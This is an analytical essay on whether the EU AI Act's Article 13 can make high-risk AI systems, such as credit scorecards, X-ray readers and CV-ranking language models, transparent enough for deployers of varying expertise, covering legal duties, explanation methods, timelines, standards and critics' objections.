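# Whether complex AI systems can be made transparent enough for deployers with varying expertise

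## What would a deployer have to understand to use an AI system correctly?

AI transparency is the availability of usable information about how an AI system works, how well it performs, where it fails and what its output means. It matters most when one organisation builds a system and another makes decisions with it. For example, a bank's loan officer may act on credit scores from a supplier's software, and a doctor may act on X-ray readings from a program the hospital bought.

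Article 13 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. High-risk systems include those used for purposes that the Act lists as risky to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The requirement has not yet taken effect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

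Critics object that a single duty of this kind ignores how much systems vary in complexity and users vary in skill. Whether the critics are right depends on what users would have to understand.

### Providers, deployers and affected persons

In the European Commission's online edition, *Article 3* of the Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. The Act also refers to affected persons without defining the term. They are the people a decision is about, such as loan applicants, patients and job-seekers.

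In law the deployer is usually an organisation. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* define "authority" as responsibility for deciding to deploy a system and for how people use it. Employees following the organisation's procedures are therefore not deployers themselves, though a freelancer or a self-employed doctor can be.

An organisation relies on people to interpret an AI system's output. Schnurr (2025) observes in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* that Article 13 addresses deployers and never mentions end users, but its references to interpreting outputs imply human users who act on the deployer's behalf. Article 14, on human oversight, explicitly requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly and to decide "in any particular situation" to disregard,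 override or reverse it (text reproduced in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, 2025).

The deployer is both an organisation that buys and checks a system, perhaps over months and with specialists' help, and a member of staff who has a few minutes to consider a single output. Information that helps the organisation may be useless to the member of staff.

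Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops methods for explaining what models do, tend to distinguish between these groups. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) cites a scheme that separates developers, users, deployers and affected parties. The Act instead relies on the provider and the deployer to consider the perspectives of end users and affected persons, as *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) points out. Article 86 gives affected persons a right to an explanation, but Schnurr takes it to cover the system's role in the decision procedure, not the output itself. What a refused applicant learns about the reasons for the decision will often depend on what the deployer's staff have understood.

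### Three systems and three deployers

A points-based credit scorecard is the simplest system worth considering. An invented but typical card gives 40 points for a bank account older than five years, 25 for two years without a missed payment and 20 for savings above 10,000, with a pass mark of 65. An applicant with an old account and good savings but a recent missed payment scores 60, and the loan officer can see why the applicant was refused and what would change the result. Such cards usually come from logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each input a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Credit scores rest predominantly on techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees, according to the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024).

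Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether a model as simple as a scorecard is an "AI system". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods such as logistic regression. ICCL, an Irish civil-liberties group, argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that logistic regression stays within the Act when organisations use it to make decisions about people. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give scoring for consumer credit and mortgages as a plain case of high-risk use, but that classification applies only to AI systems and does not settle what counts as one. Either way, the scorecard is a useful baseline for comparison with more complicated systems.

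The second system is a deep network that reads X-rays. It learns by adjusting millions of numerical parameters until its answers match the labels that medical experts have given the training images. No single parameter has a meaning that a radiologist could look up.

The third is a large language model that ranks job applications and may add a written reason for each rank. The European Commission classes a suggested hire as a recommendation if people then evaluate it, and as a decision if the employer applies it automatically. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, stresses that human evaluation does not take the tool out of the high-risk category.

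One deployer is a bank with a model-validation team, whose statisticians test models before and during use. They have technical expertise, meaning knowledge of machine learning and statistics. Another is a hospital ward, where the doctors and nurses have deep domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the work itself, but most have never trained a model. The third is a ten-person firm whose owner does the hiring between other jobs and has little of either kind of expertise.

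Any of these deployers might use any of these systems, since banks also hire people and small firms also extend credit. The legal roles can change too. A bank that builds its own scorecard is both provider and deployer. If a credit agency runs the scorecard and sells the scores, the agency is the deployer, even though a loan officer elsewhere acts on them. Under Article 25 of the Act, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines on prohibited practices, anyone who adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The owner of a small firm who sets up an ordinary chatbot to sift CVs may therefore have taken on those duties.

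### How it works, why this output, and when to distrust it

"Understanding the system" can mean at least three things, and a person can have one without the others.

General knowledge of how a system works includes the type of model, its training data and how it fits into the surrounding software. Schnurr notes that this knowledge lets people anticipate the system's general capabilities and shortcomings. If the owner of the small firm learns that a ranking tool runs on a language model, they can expect a CV's wording to matter as well as the qualifications in it. This knowledge mainly helps deployers decide which system to buy. According to Recital 72 in the Act's preamble, which explains the purpose of the transparency rules, deployers should be better placed to choose the right system and know its intended and precluded uses, among other things.

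Knowing why the system gave a particular output matters in daily use. A loan officer needs to know this to explain a rejection to an applicant, or to notice that the score rests on an outdated income figure. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the Act into a checklist for hiring tools, asks what information the human overseer receives in each case and whether oversight happens after every critical step or only at the end. A recruiter who sees only the final ranking is unlikely to find out why a good candidate was screened out earlier.

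A person also needs to know when not to trust the output, so that they can override it. Suppose an AI system that reads X-rays misses fractures in small children far more often than in adults. A doctor who knows this can override it sensibly without knowing how the network works or why it called a particular image normal. Conversely, a loan officer may know every line of the scorecard but not know that the bank fitted it to data from before a recession, when a missed payment meant something different.

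The kinds of knowledge a deployer needs don't correspond neatly to the decisions they make. A hospital choosing between two X-ray readers will want their error rates as well as a description of how they work, and a strange reason for one output can be the first sign that the output is wrong. It also matters who has the knowledge. The purchasing team may read about the system's weakness with children before signing the contract, while the doctor who needs the warning is on a night shift three years later.

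### A vocabulary that researchers do not share

Schnurr reports that the technical literature uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" in different senses and sometimes interchangeably. The US standards institute NIST ties transparency to what happened in a system, explainability to how the system reached a decision and interpretability to why it did. Some researchers treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing, but Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish them. In their usage, a linear regression is interpretable because a reasonably skilled person can follow it from input to output, but it is not explainable until another method puts its workings into a form that a layperson can use.

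Schnurr writes that humans can readily interpret the weights of a logistic regression, while Gyevnar and colleagues write that the weights of a linear regressor will probably mean nothing to a layperson. The two models are closely related, and both statements are reasonable because they concern different readers. Interpretability depends on the person as well as the model, so the bank's statisticians and the owner of the small firm will not find the same things interpretable.

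Lawyers and engineers also want transparency for different reasons. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that researchers in explainable AI treat transparency as an end in itself, a property of the algorithm, whereas the law treats it as a means to other things, such as accountability. Disclosure alone achieves little on the legal view. Schnurr gives the example of a provider publishing a language model's billions of parameters, which would hardly help readers understand its outputs.

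The following senses keep the main terms apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The availability of usable information about a system: how it works, how well it performs, where it fails and what its output means | The supplier of the X-ray reader gives the hospital its error rates by age group. |
| Interpretability | The degree to which a person can understand why a system gives a certain output | The loan officer can retrace every point in a refused applicant's score. |
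| Black-box model | A model whose outputs people cannot anticipate by inspecting its structure and parameters | A radiologist with a printout of the X-ray network's parameters still could not predict its next reading. |
| Intrinsically interpretable model | A model simple enough for people to read directly | The whole credit scorecard fits on one page. |
| Post-hoc explanation of one output | An account of a single black-box output, which a separate method produces after the model exists | A heat map marks the part of one X-ray that most affected the reading. |
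| Post-hoc explanation of overall behaviour | The same kind of account for the model's behaviour across many cases | A chart shows that years of experience move the job ranking more than anything else, on average. |
| Feature attribution | A post-hoc explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output | Blood pressure added 0.20 to a patient's estimated risk and age added 0.05. |
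| Counterfactual explanation | A nearby input that would have received a different output | The bank's model would have approved the applicant with 14,000 in the account instead of 4,000. |

Feature attribution methods, of which SHAP is the best known, and counterfactuals are both meant to explain why a system gave a particular output. Neither was designed to show when that output is wrong. When a model is mistaken about a patient, an accurate explanation of how it reached the mistake will contain the same sort of numbers as an explanation of a correct output.

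### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance is a practical test of whether a deployer is using an AI system appropriately. It means following the system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following the output when it is wrong.

General trust or general suspicion is not enough, because a deployer has to know which of the system's answers to doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system answers yes or no to whether an X-ray shows a fracture and is right on 90 of 100 images. A doctor who always follows it also gets 90 right. A second doctor overrides ten answers at random and gets 82 right on average, because about nine of those ten were already correct. A third doctor also overrides ten answers, but chooses the ten wrong ones and gets all 100 right.

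Two rates measure whether staff rely on a system appropriately: the share of its right outputs that they follow and the share of its wrong outputs that they override. A doctor who always follows the system scores 100% on the first and zero on the second. For the organisation, appropriate reliance also includes earlier decisions, such as not using a system for patients on whom it performs poorly.

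Measuring those rates requires eventually finding out the right answer. For X-rays, a later scan may show it. Lending and hiring are harder, because a refused borrower never gets the chance to repay and a rejected candidate never does the job, so many wrong refusals go undetected.

A person's sense of having understood is a poor substitute for such a measurement. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in the bank. The bank refuses her a loan and gives her a counterfactual explanation that she would have been approved with a balance of $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year, and apply again at 34. The plan is sensible, but nobody has confirmed its assumptions that a higher income or a balance above $14,000 would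 do no harm, and that the explanation will still hold when she is two years older. She may also suppose that the bank would give similar applicants much the same explanation.

These assumptions may all hold for a simple model, but with a complex one they can all be false even when the explanation is formally correct, because the explanation covers only one combination of inputs and the applicant's plan would give her a different one. Günther and colleagues concede that a bank might be unlikely to use such an erratic model, but the example they plot comes from a random forest, a popular method that combines many decision trees. In that example, a person who goes beyond the suggested change in working hours loses the favourable result again. The paper argues about what explanations permit people to conclude and does not test what applicants believe, but a loan officer who passes on the bank's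 advice would be relying on the same assumptions.

Neither the applicant nor the loan officer can tell from the explanation which kind of model the bank has, and asking them whether the explanation makes sense would not reveal it either. A better check would be to have them predict the model's answer for a 34-year-old with $15,000 in the bank, then run the model and compare.

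## What does the EU AI Act require providers to make transparent?

The first paragraph of Article 13 of the AI Act sets out how transparent a high-risk system has to be. The rest deals with the instructions for use that providers must supply to deployers with every such system. The article does not prescribe any way of measuring whether deployers have understood a system.

### The duty to design for transparency

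Article 13 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online text as of July 2026, requires providers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret" their output and use it appropriately. Because the duty is to "enable" interpretation, a provider must make correct interpretation possible, but it is not responsible under Article 13 if, for example, a hospital keeps the instructions where ward staff won't read them.

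The Act defines neither "interpret" nor "appropriately". Recital 72 goes further than the article by saying that deployers should be able to understand how the system works, evaluate its functionality and grasp its strengths and limitations. Recitals help courts read an article but create no duties of their own.

The paragraph then requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" so that providers and deployers can meet their other obligations under the Act. Those obligations give a rough measure of what is appropriate. A bank has to use the scoring system as instructed, have people oversee it and monitor how it performs, so the provider has to give the bank enough information to do those things. The Act leaves the type open, so it could be a manual, a heat map on the screen or a model simple enough to read. It also leaves the degree open because, as Schnurr points out, it lists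 kinds of information without fixing how detailed they must be.

This wording is loose enough that it can apply to both a scorecard and a neural network that reads X-rays. If the Act can answer the objection that one rule treats all systems and users alike, it will be largely through wording like this. But the looseness also means that neither a provider nor an inspector can tell from the paragraph how much transparency is enough.

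### Instructions that deployers can understand

Paragraph 2 requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". It is hard to be both concise and complete. A list of every condition under which an AI system that reads X-rays loses accuracy might take a hundred pages, and a two-page summary would leave some out.

Whether instructions are easy to understand depends on the reader. A bank's statisticians would understand a table of error rates at different decision thresholds, but the owner of a ten-person firm might not know what a threshold is. Under Recital 72, providers should consider the "needs and foreseeable knowledge of the target deployers". A company that markets a CV-ranking tool to small firms should therefore write for people like that owner. The recital does not settle whether one document is enough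 if the company also sells the tool to multinationals. It recommends illustrative examples, for instance of uses that the provider rules out. The instructions should also be in a language that the target deployers can easily understand, as determined by each member state.

### What the instructions must contain

Paragraph 3 lists the minimum contents. Some of the qualifiers are trivial and others could remove an item altogether.

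| Point | What the instructions must cover | Qualifier | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Name and contact details of the provider and any authorised representative | "where applicable", for the representative | Very little |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | None | How broadly a provider may describe the purpose |
| (b)(ii) | Tested and expected accuracy, with the metrics, plus robustness, cybersecurity and whatever may affect them | "known and foreseeable" circumstances | How hard a provider must look for weaknesses |
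| (b)(iii) | Circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | "known or foreseeable", including "reasonably foreseeable misuse" | Which misuses a provider should have anticipated |
| (b)(iv) | The system's technical means of providing information that helps to explain its output | "where applicable" | Whether a system may lack such means |
| (b)(v) | Performance for specific people or groups | "when appropriate" | Which groups, and how finely to divide them |
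| (b)(vi) | Input specifications and relevant facts about training, validation and test data | "when appropriate" | How much a provider may keep to itself |
| (b)(vii) | Information that lets deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately | "where applicable" | When deployers can do without it |
| (c) | Changes that the provider planned before the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements | "if any" | Very little |
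| (d) | Measures for human oversight, including technical aids to interpreting outputs | None | Whether every system needs such aids |
| (e) | Computing needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | "necessary" maintenance | How often a provider should update the system |
| (f) | How deployers can collect, store and interpret the system's logs | "where relevant" | Which deployers need to read logs |

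Providers must always state the purpose, the accuracy figures and the known risks. Points (iv) and (vii), which come closest to explaining why a system produced a given output, are required only "where applicable". Read literally, point (iv) requires a provider to describe any explanatory functions the system has, but not to build them. The provider of a system that reads X-rays and outputs only yes or no would then have nothing to report under that point.

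The words "where applicable" are harder to make sense of in point (vii), because paragraph 1 requires that deployers be able to interpret the output of every high-risk system. Such information might not be applicable to, for example, a safety component that stops a machine on its own, with nobody reading its output. A provider would struggle to argue the same for a credit score, a fracture reading or a ranking of job candidates.

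The phrase "when appropriate" in point (v) seems to leave a larger gap. Suppose again that the X-ray reader misses fractures in small children far more often than in adults. A provider might decide that a breakdown by age is not appropriate and print only the overall accuracy. If it knows about the weakness, points (ii) and (iii) still apply, because a patient's age is then a known circumstance that affects accuracy and endangers health. It is more troubling if the provider never tested the system on children and so knows of no problem. Whether those points apply then depends on whether an authority thinks the provider should have foreseen one.

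Information about data, under point (vi), helps a deployer judge whether the test results will apply to its own setting. A hospital that treats mostly elderly patients would want to know if the test images came from a sports clinic. Schnurr notes that providers have legitimate reasons to summarise such information, because details of a model or its test data can reveal trade secrets. However, a summary must be detailed enough for the deployer to draw meaningful conclusions.

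The instructions for use contain only some of the information that providers must document. Article 11 requires fuller technical documentation, which goes to the authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that carry out external conformity assessments. Article 13 gives deployers no general right to see it.

### How the Act divides the work

Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can effectively oversee, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to Schnurr, deployers also have to follow the instructions for use, keep the automatic logs under their control, monitor the system in operation and pass relevant information back to the provider. They must tell workers and their representatives when they introduce a high-risk system in the workplace.

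A provider can therefore expect some competence from deployers, who can expect some clarity in the instructions. If the owner of the small firm misreads a ranking, the provider may blame the owner's lack of training and the owner may blame the manual, and the Act gives no formula for deciding who is right.

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, weakened this article. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account the staff's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, and the context of use. They do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislators reasoned that a stringent duty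 did not suit every kind of provider and deployer and burdened smaller companies in particular.

The same regulation did not change Articles 13 and 26. A small firm that uses a high-risk hiring tool will still need someone competent to oversee it, even though the firm's general duty to train staff is now light.

Article 86 covers most of the listed high-risk systems. When a deployer bases a decision on such a system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. On Schnurr's reading, the deployer does not have to explain the output itself. A bank could then perhaps tell an applicant it refused that it uses a credit score, that staff review the score and that the score was the main ground for refusal, without saying what produced the score.

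AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right seems to have limited practical significance because EU data protection law already gives people a right to information about fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that law rather broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

Article 50 is also commonly described as a transparency rule, but it has a different purpose. It requires, among other things, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and that providers mark AI-generated content. A chatbot provider can comply by displaying a notice, without helping users interpret the chatbot's answers. The law firm COBALT (2026) stresses that the Article 50 duties have applied since 2 August 2026 despite the delay to the high-risk rules. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until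 2 December 2026 to start marking their content.

### Does each output need an explanation?

The Act may require the provider of the X-ray reader only to supply a good manual, or it may also require reasons for each reading. Lawyers and computer scientists have disagreed about this since the Commission proposed the Act in 2021.

Whether a manual can help a doctor interpret a system's output depends on what "interpret" means. Suppose a fracture-detection system gives an image a score of 0.8. The doctor might interpret the score by knowing that about 80% of images with that score turn out to show a fracture, which the manual can explain once for all patients. But if interpreting the score means knowing what in this patient's image produced it, the manual can't help, because the provider wrote it before the image was taken.

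Schnurr concludes that documentation is generally sufficient, because deployers who know a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations can often infer why it gave a certain output. On this reading, a provider needs an intrinsically interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation method only where nothing else would address a particular risk.

The Act's text gives this view some support. The main instrument named in Article 13 is a document, the points on explaining and interpreting outputs apply only "where applicable", and the preamble calls for measures that are proportionate and take account of the state of the art. Schnurr also argues that a blanket duty to use simple models or post-hoc explanations might do harm, because simple models tend to lose accuracy and post-hoc explanations can be wrong or unstable. A system that reports how uncertain it is about each output may sometimes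 be more useful than one that gives reasons. Amazon, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, supported the research project behind the paper. These companies might have to meet the duties themselves, though Schnurr writes in a personal capacity.

By Schnurr's account, Panigutti, Hamon, Hupont and colleagues (2023) had similarly argued in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* that the Act does not mandate explainable-AI methods and relies mainly on transparency, documentation and human oversight. For them, useful documentation includes the intended purpose, failure scenarios and organisational measures against risk. In a briefing, CERRE (2022), the Brussels think tank that later published Schnurr's paper, also found that the proposed Act dealt with a system's overall behaviour and left out explanations of single results. It did not welcome the omission because it considered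 explaining single results the biggest practical challenge for providers and users.

Both analyses concern the 2021 proposal, and the text changed afterwards. The proposal did not contain point (iv), on information relevant to explaining the output, or point (vii), on information for interpreting it, and it had no equivalent of Article 86. An argument based on the law not mentioning explanations was stronger in 2023 than it is now, although Schnurr, who worked from the final text, still agrees with its conclusion.

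Panigutti and colleagues report two stricter positions. Some people argue that providers will have to replace black-box models with transparent ones, and others argue that explanation techniques might help providers comply.

The best textual argument for a stricter reading is based on the structure of Article 13. Paragraph 1 covers how providers design and develop the system, while paragraph 2 separately requires them to supply instructions. If a well-written manual could always satisfy paragraph 1, it is hard to see why the legislators wrote it as a design requirement. Point (d) mentions technical measures to help deployers interpret outputs, which suggests that the legislators expected systems to include such measures. Under Article 14, overseers are expected to decide case by case whether to override the system, and the article refers to the interpretation tools and methods available to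 them. General error rates give overseers little basis for that decision, since they don't distinguish between two patients with the same score.

The Act does not prohibit black-box models, and its duty to describe "where applicable" how a system helps to explain its output would make little sense if every lawful system were understandable without help. Gyevnar and colleagues, also writing about the draft, would ask which design decisions help or hinder the kind of transparency the law is meant to achieve. They think it is a mistake to treat the Act's transparency requirements as engineering instructions that the right design decision could satisfy.

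Gyevnar and colleagues point out that many explanation tools meet the Act's definition of an AI system, so the law might treat a tool and the model it explains as two separate systems. They also found no guidance in the draft Act on how to certify that a system is transparent, which left room for providers to regulate themselves.

The most defensible reading of Article 13's wording is that providers must enable deployers to interpret a system's output but can choose how. No clause requires them to explain every output, nor does any let them rely on documentation if deployers who have read it still cannot interpret the output. Schnurr's reading is right for systems where documentation works, but whether it works for a given system and group of staff has to be settled more by experiment than by legal analysis.

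### When the duties start

Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The legislators blamed the delay on late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

Article 86 was not postponed and has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. A refused applicant who invoked it before December 2027 would probably be told that the bank's system is not yet legally high-risk.

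Many systems will be exempt from Article 13 for longer. The Act will cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a company that lawfully sells the first copy of its X-ray reader in early 2028 can still sell identical copies to private clinics in 2031 without meeting Article 13. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. A hiring tool whose provider regularly rebuilds it around a new language model is more likely to lose the exemption than a scorecard that stays the same for years.

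Article 13 may also apply only in part to some regulated products. The amended Act allows the Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where certain product laws, including those on medical devices, already provide equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements and which products. AI in machinery now falls under a separate regime, which requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

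### Guidelines and standards

The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 13, and on Articles 25 and 26. The amending regulation sets no deadline for these, but sets one of 1 August 2027 for guidance on how the Act fits with product law. The draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026 instead help providers and deployers work out whether a system is high-risk (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). They had been due on 2 February, and more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and standards were missing.

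Technical standards could matter more than guidelines. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to draft standards for ten areas of the Act, including transparency and information for users. A provider that follows one of these standards gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. The presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

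Transparency has moved between draft standards several times. In a 2025 entry, Serbia's standards institute (ISS) listed it with logging and human oversight in Part 1 of a planned "AI trustworthiness framework". In March 2026, ISS registered a new project, prEN 18229-3, covering both transparency and human oversight. The drafters have since separated the two, and transparency now has its own draft, prEN 18229-2. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes this draft as a source of terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector. Older documents use the same number for a draft on accuracy and robustness.

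Part 3 now covers only human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, published it as a draft on 7 August 2026 and invited public comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Part 1, which now covers only logging, went out for comment in May.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards so that they would be ready by the end of 2026. They had a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, and they allowed a standard to skip its final vote if the public consultation goes well. The drafters will then address the comments only in the next version, so the first edition of a standard may be published with known objections unanswered.

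If documentation alone is enough to meet the transparency standard, a provider that meets it will be presumed to comply with Article 13 once the Commission lists the standard. An authority that reads Article 13 more strictly would then have to prove that deployers cannot interpret the system's output.

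## Does a single transparency rule ignore differences in complexity and skill?

Critics have attacked the breadth of the AI Act's requirements on several grounds, and their points combine into a stronger objection than any of them makes separately:

1. High-risk systems range from points-based scorecards to large language models.
2. The people who use them range from statisticians to people with no technical training.
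3. Whether someone can interpret an output depends on both the system and the person.
4. Article 13 sets one standard for every combination of system and person.
5. That standard must therefore be unattainable for some combinations, or so low that it requires almost nothing of the others.

Schnurr makes most of the points in the argument against a single transparency rule but does not accept its conclusion. Schnurr would keep Article 13 and add more detailed guidance for each area of use. High-risk systems process tables, images, text and video for very different purposes, which Schnurr says makes it "inherently difficult" to derive criteria that are both general and useful. Researchers also struggle to measure interpretability objectively, and it depends on the audience, so it is hard to say how much is enough.

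A single transparency rule could require staff to be able to retrace how a system got from its input to its output. A loan officer can do this for a scorecard in a minute, but nobody can do it for an X-ray network with millions of parameters in terms that a doctor could check. The rule could instead require only that staff know what the output refers to, for example that 0.8 is the estimated chance of a fracture. Almost any doctor or nurse could meet that requirement after a short briefing and still accept every wrong reading.

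### Impossible, too costly or too vague

Someone who says that Article 13 can't work may mean that compliance is impossible for some systems, that it is possible but costs too much, or that the wording is too vague to enforce. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

*Transparency in the Labyrinths of the EU AI Act* (Makauskaite-Samuole, 2025) starts from the claim that complete transparency in AI is impossible. That is probably true, but Article 13 requires only enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. To show that even this is impossible, a critic would need to find a combination of system and deployer for which no explanation, documentation or training works. Mathematical limits on explanations would help make that case, as would experiments in which well-trained staff with good information still can't tell which outputs to reject. The failure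 of one explanation method would prove little, because the provider could try another or publish detailed error rates instead. Success with radiologists would also not show that the owner of a small firm could interpret and use a system's output appropriately.

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, is more concerned with unnecessary burdens. Ebers, a professor of IT law whose paper had the support of the technology trade association CCIA Europe, argues that the Act should have imposed different burdens on different designs, because its high-risk requirements mainly address the risks of machine learning but also apply to much more predictable software. Ebers quotes the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel, who writes that the Act "indirectly sanctions those that are safer and easier to control".

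This complaint is weaker against the transparency rule than against the high-risk rules as a whole. A provider can explain a scorecard in a few pages, so complying with Article 13 should cost much less for a scorecard than for a neural network. The provider would still have to pay for requirements such as record-keeping and the conformity assessment, which aren't much cheaper for a simple model. Some scorecards may also fall outside the Act.

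For complex systems, the main drawback of a transparency rule may be lost accuracy, if the only way to make a system understandable is to use a simpler model. Ebers points out that EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer keep an opaque model if it can demonstrate that the benefits outweigh the risks. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off, because the Act deals with risks and their prevention and does not weigh benefits against them. Ebers thinks authorities should still weigh benefits against risks when they implement the Act.

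To find out whether transparency does more harm than good, researchers would have to test the staff and the model together. In a hypothetical example, an opaque model for reading X-rays misses 5 of every 100 fractures, and the doctors using it catch one of those five, so four patients go untreated. A simpler model misses 9. If the doctors understand it well enough to catch six of those, only three patients go untreated, and the simpler model is the better choice despite its lower accuracy. If they catch only three, six patients go untreated, and the hospital should keep the opaque model.

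The claim that Article 13 is too vague is closest to Schnurr's own warning that the Act's flexible wording can lead to inconsistent implementation and higher costs. Makauskaite-Samuole objects that the Act gives providers wide discretion over what they share with deployers. Researchers could test the vagueness claim directly by giving several inspectors the same system and instructions for use, and seeing whether they agree on whether the provider has complied. National authorities have no track record to examine yet.

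A vague rule can also be costly, because a provider that doesn't know how much transparency is enough may pay for more than the rule requires. It is harder to argue that Article 13 is both vague and impossible to satisfy for the same system and deployer, because nobody can show that a provider is unable to meet a requirement without knowing what the requirement is.

Makauskaite-Samuole objects mainly that the Act's transparency rules are fragmented and uneven, which is almost the reverse of the objection to a single rule. The rules have many exemptions whose logic is hard to follow. They favour law enforcement, for instance, and give smaller organisations simpler duties even though their systems may be as risky as those of large companies. The Act also concentrates on a system's entry to the market, so transparency problems may emerge only later. Makauskaite-Samuole concludes that the Act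 is progressive but needs fine-tuning.

### Disclosure instead of explanation

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, argue that giving deployers a simplified account when they can't understand a complex system has distorted the whole debate about transparency. Transparency originally meant that people could see something for themselves. In discussions of AI, and in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, it has come to mean that the provider describes or explains something that outsiders still can't see. The provider decides what goes into the explanation, and nobody outside checks whether it is accurate. Once lawmakers accept explanations as a substitute, companies can argue that they don't need to open the black box or give up any trade secrecy.

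In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children were taken into care. When victims tried to challenge the system, they were told that officials couldn't access the algorithm's inputs. Officials reportedly justified decisions by saying "because the algorithm said so". The officials used the system but apparently understood it no better than the families did.

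Busuioc and colleagues want providers to disclose original information so that bodies such as courts and parliaments can examine it. They consider disclosure necessary but not sufficient for accountability. Their position weakens the part of the objection that depends on users' lack of skill. A nurse doesn't need to understand an X-ray system's test records if an independent statistician can use them to discover that the system performs badly on children. But the nurse still has to decide what to do with the system's next result, and disclosure to experts helps only if somebody passes on their findings.

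### One rule can require different things

Article 13 is a single rule, but what counts as "appropriate" transparency under it depends on the system and on the deployers it is meant for. It is more like a law that tells drivers to keep to a safe speed for the conditions, which requires different speeds in fog and in sunshine, than a limit of 50 km/h for every driver. The fourth premise of the objection is therefore true of the article's wording but not of what it requires.

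This is a good reply to the claim that one rule must be either impossible or empty, but it strengthens the complaint about vagueness. Rules about safe driving work fairly well because drivers, police officers and judges have long experience of what is safe in fog, but nobody has comparable experience of how much a recruiter needs to know about a language model.

Schnurr's proposed guidelines for each risk domain would supply some of what is missing. They could specify which uses require staff to have an explanation of each output. They could also set common performance measures and standard test data, so that a hospital could compare two AI systems that read X-rays. Schnurr concedes that domains can be too broad or too narrow. A single guideline for all of employment would have to cover both CV-ranking and the monitoring of warehouse workers, but separate guidelines for every product would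 bring back the fragmentation that a general law is supposed to avoid.

### When nobody on site can interpret the system

The objection also overlooks that companies choose the combinations of system and deployer. A provider can state in the instructions that only trained radiologists should use its X-ray reader, and a ten-person firm that can't make sense of a language model's rankings can buy a simpler tool or read the applications itself. If no amount of information would enable a deployer's staff to interpret a system, perhaps they shouldn't use it for high-risk decisions, in which case a transparency standard should rule out that combination.

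How convincing this is depends on what would happen without the system. A small firm with thirty applications can manage without a ranking tool. A rural hospital with no radiologist at night would have to rely on a junior doctor, who might miss more fractures than an AI system that nobody there understands. Schnurr reports that some scholars defend black-box models, arguing that accuracy can matter more than explanation and that human decisions are often just as opaque to other people. Schnurr adds that the established ways of holding people accountable for their decisions don't apply directly to AI systems.

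A strict reading could also benefit large companies most. A bank can hire statisticians to interpret an opaque model, while a small lender would have to do without the model. Whether that is unfair or prudent depends on how much the statisticians improve the bank's decisions.

### Complexity as an excuse

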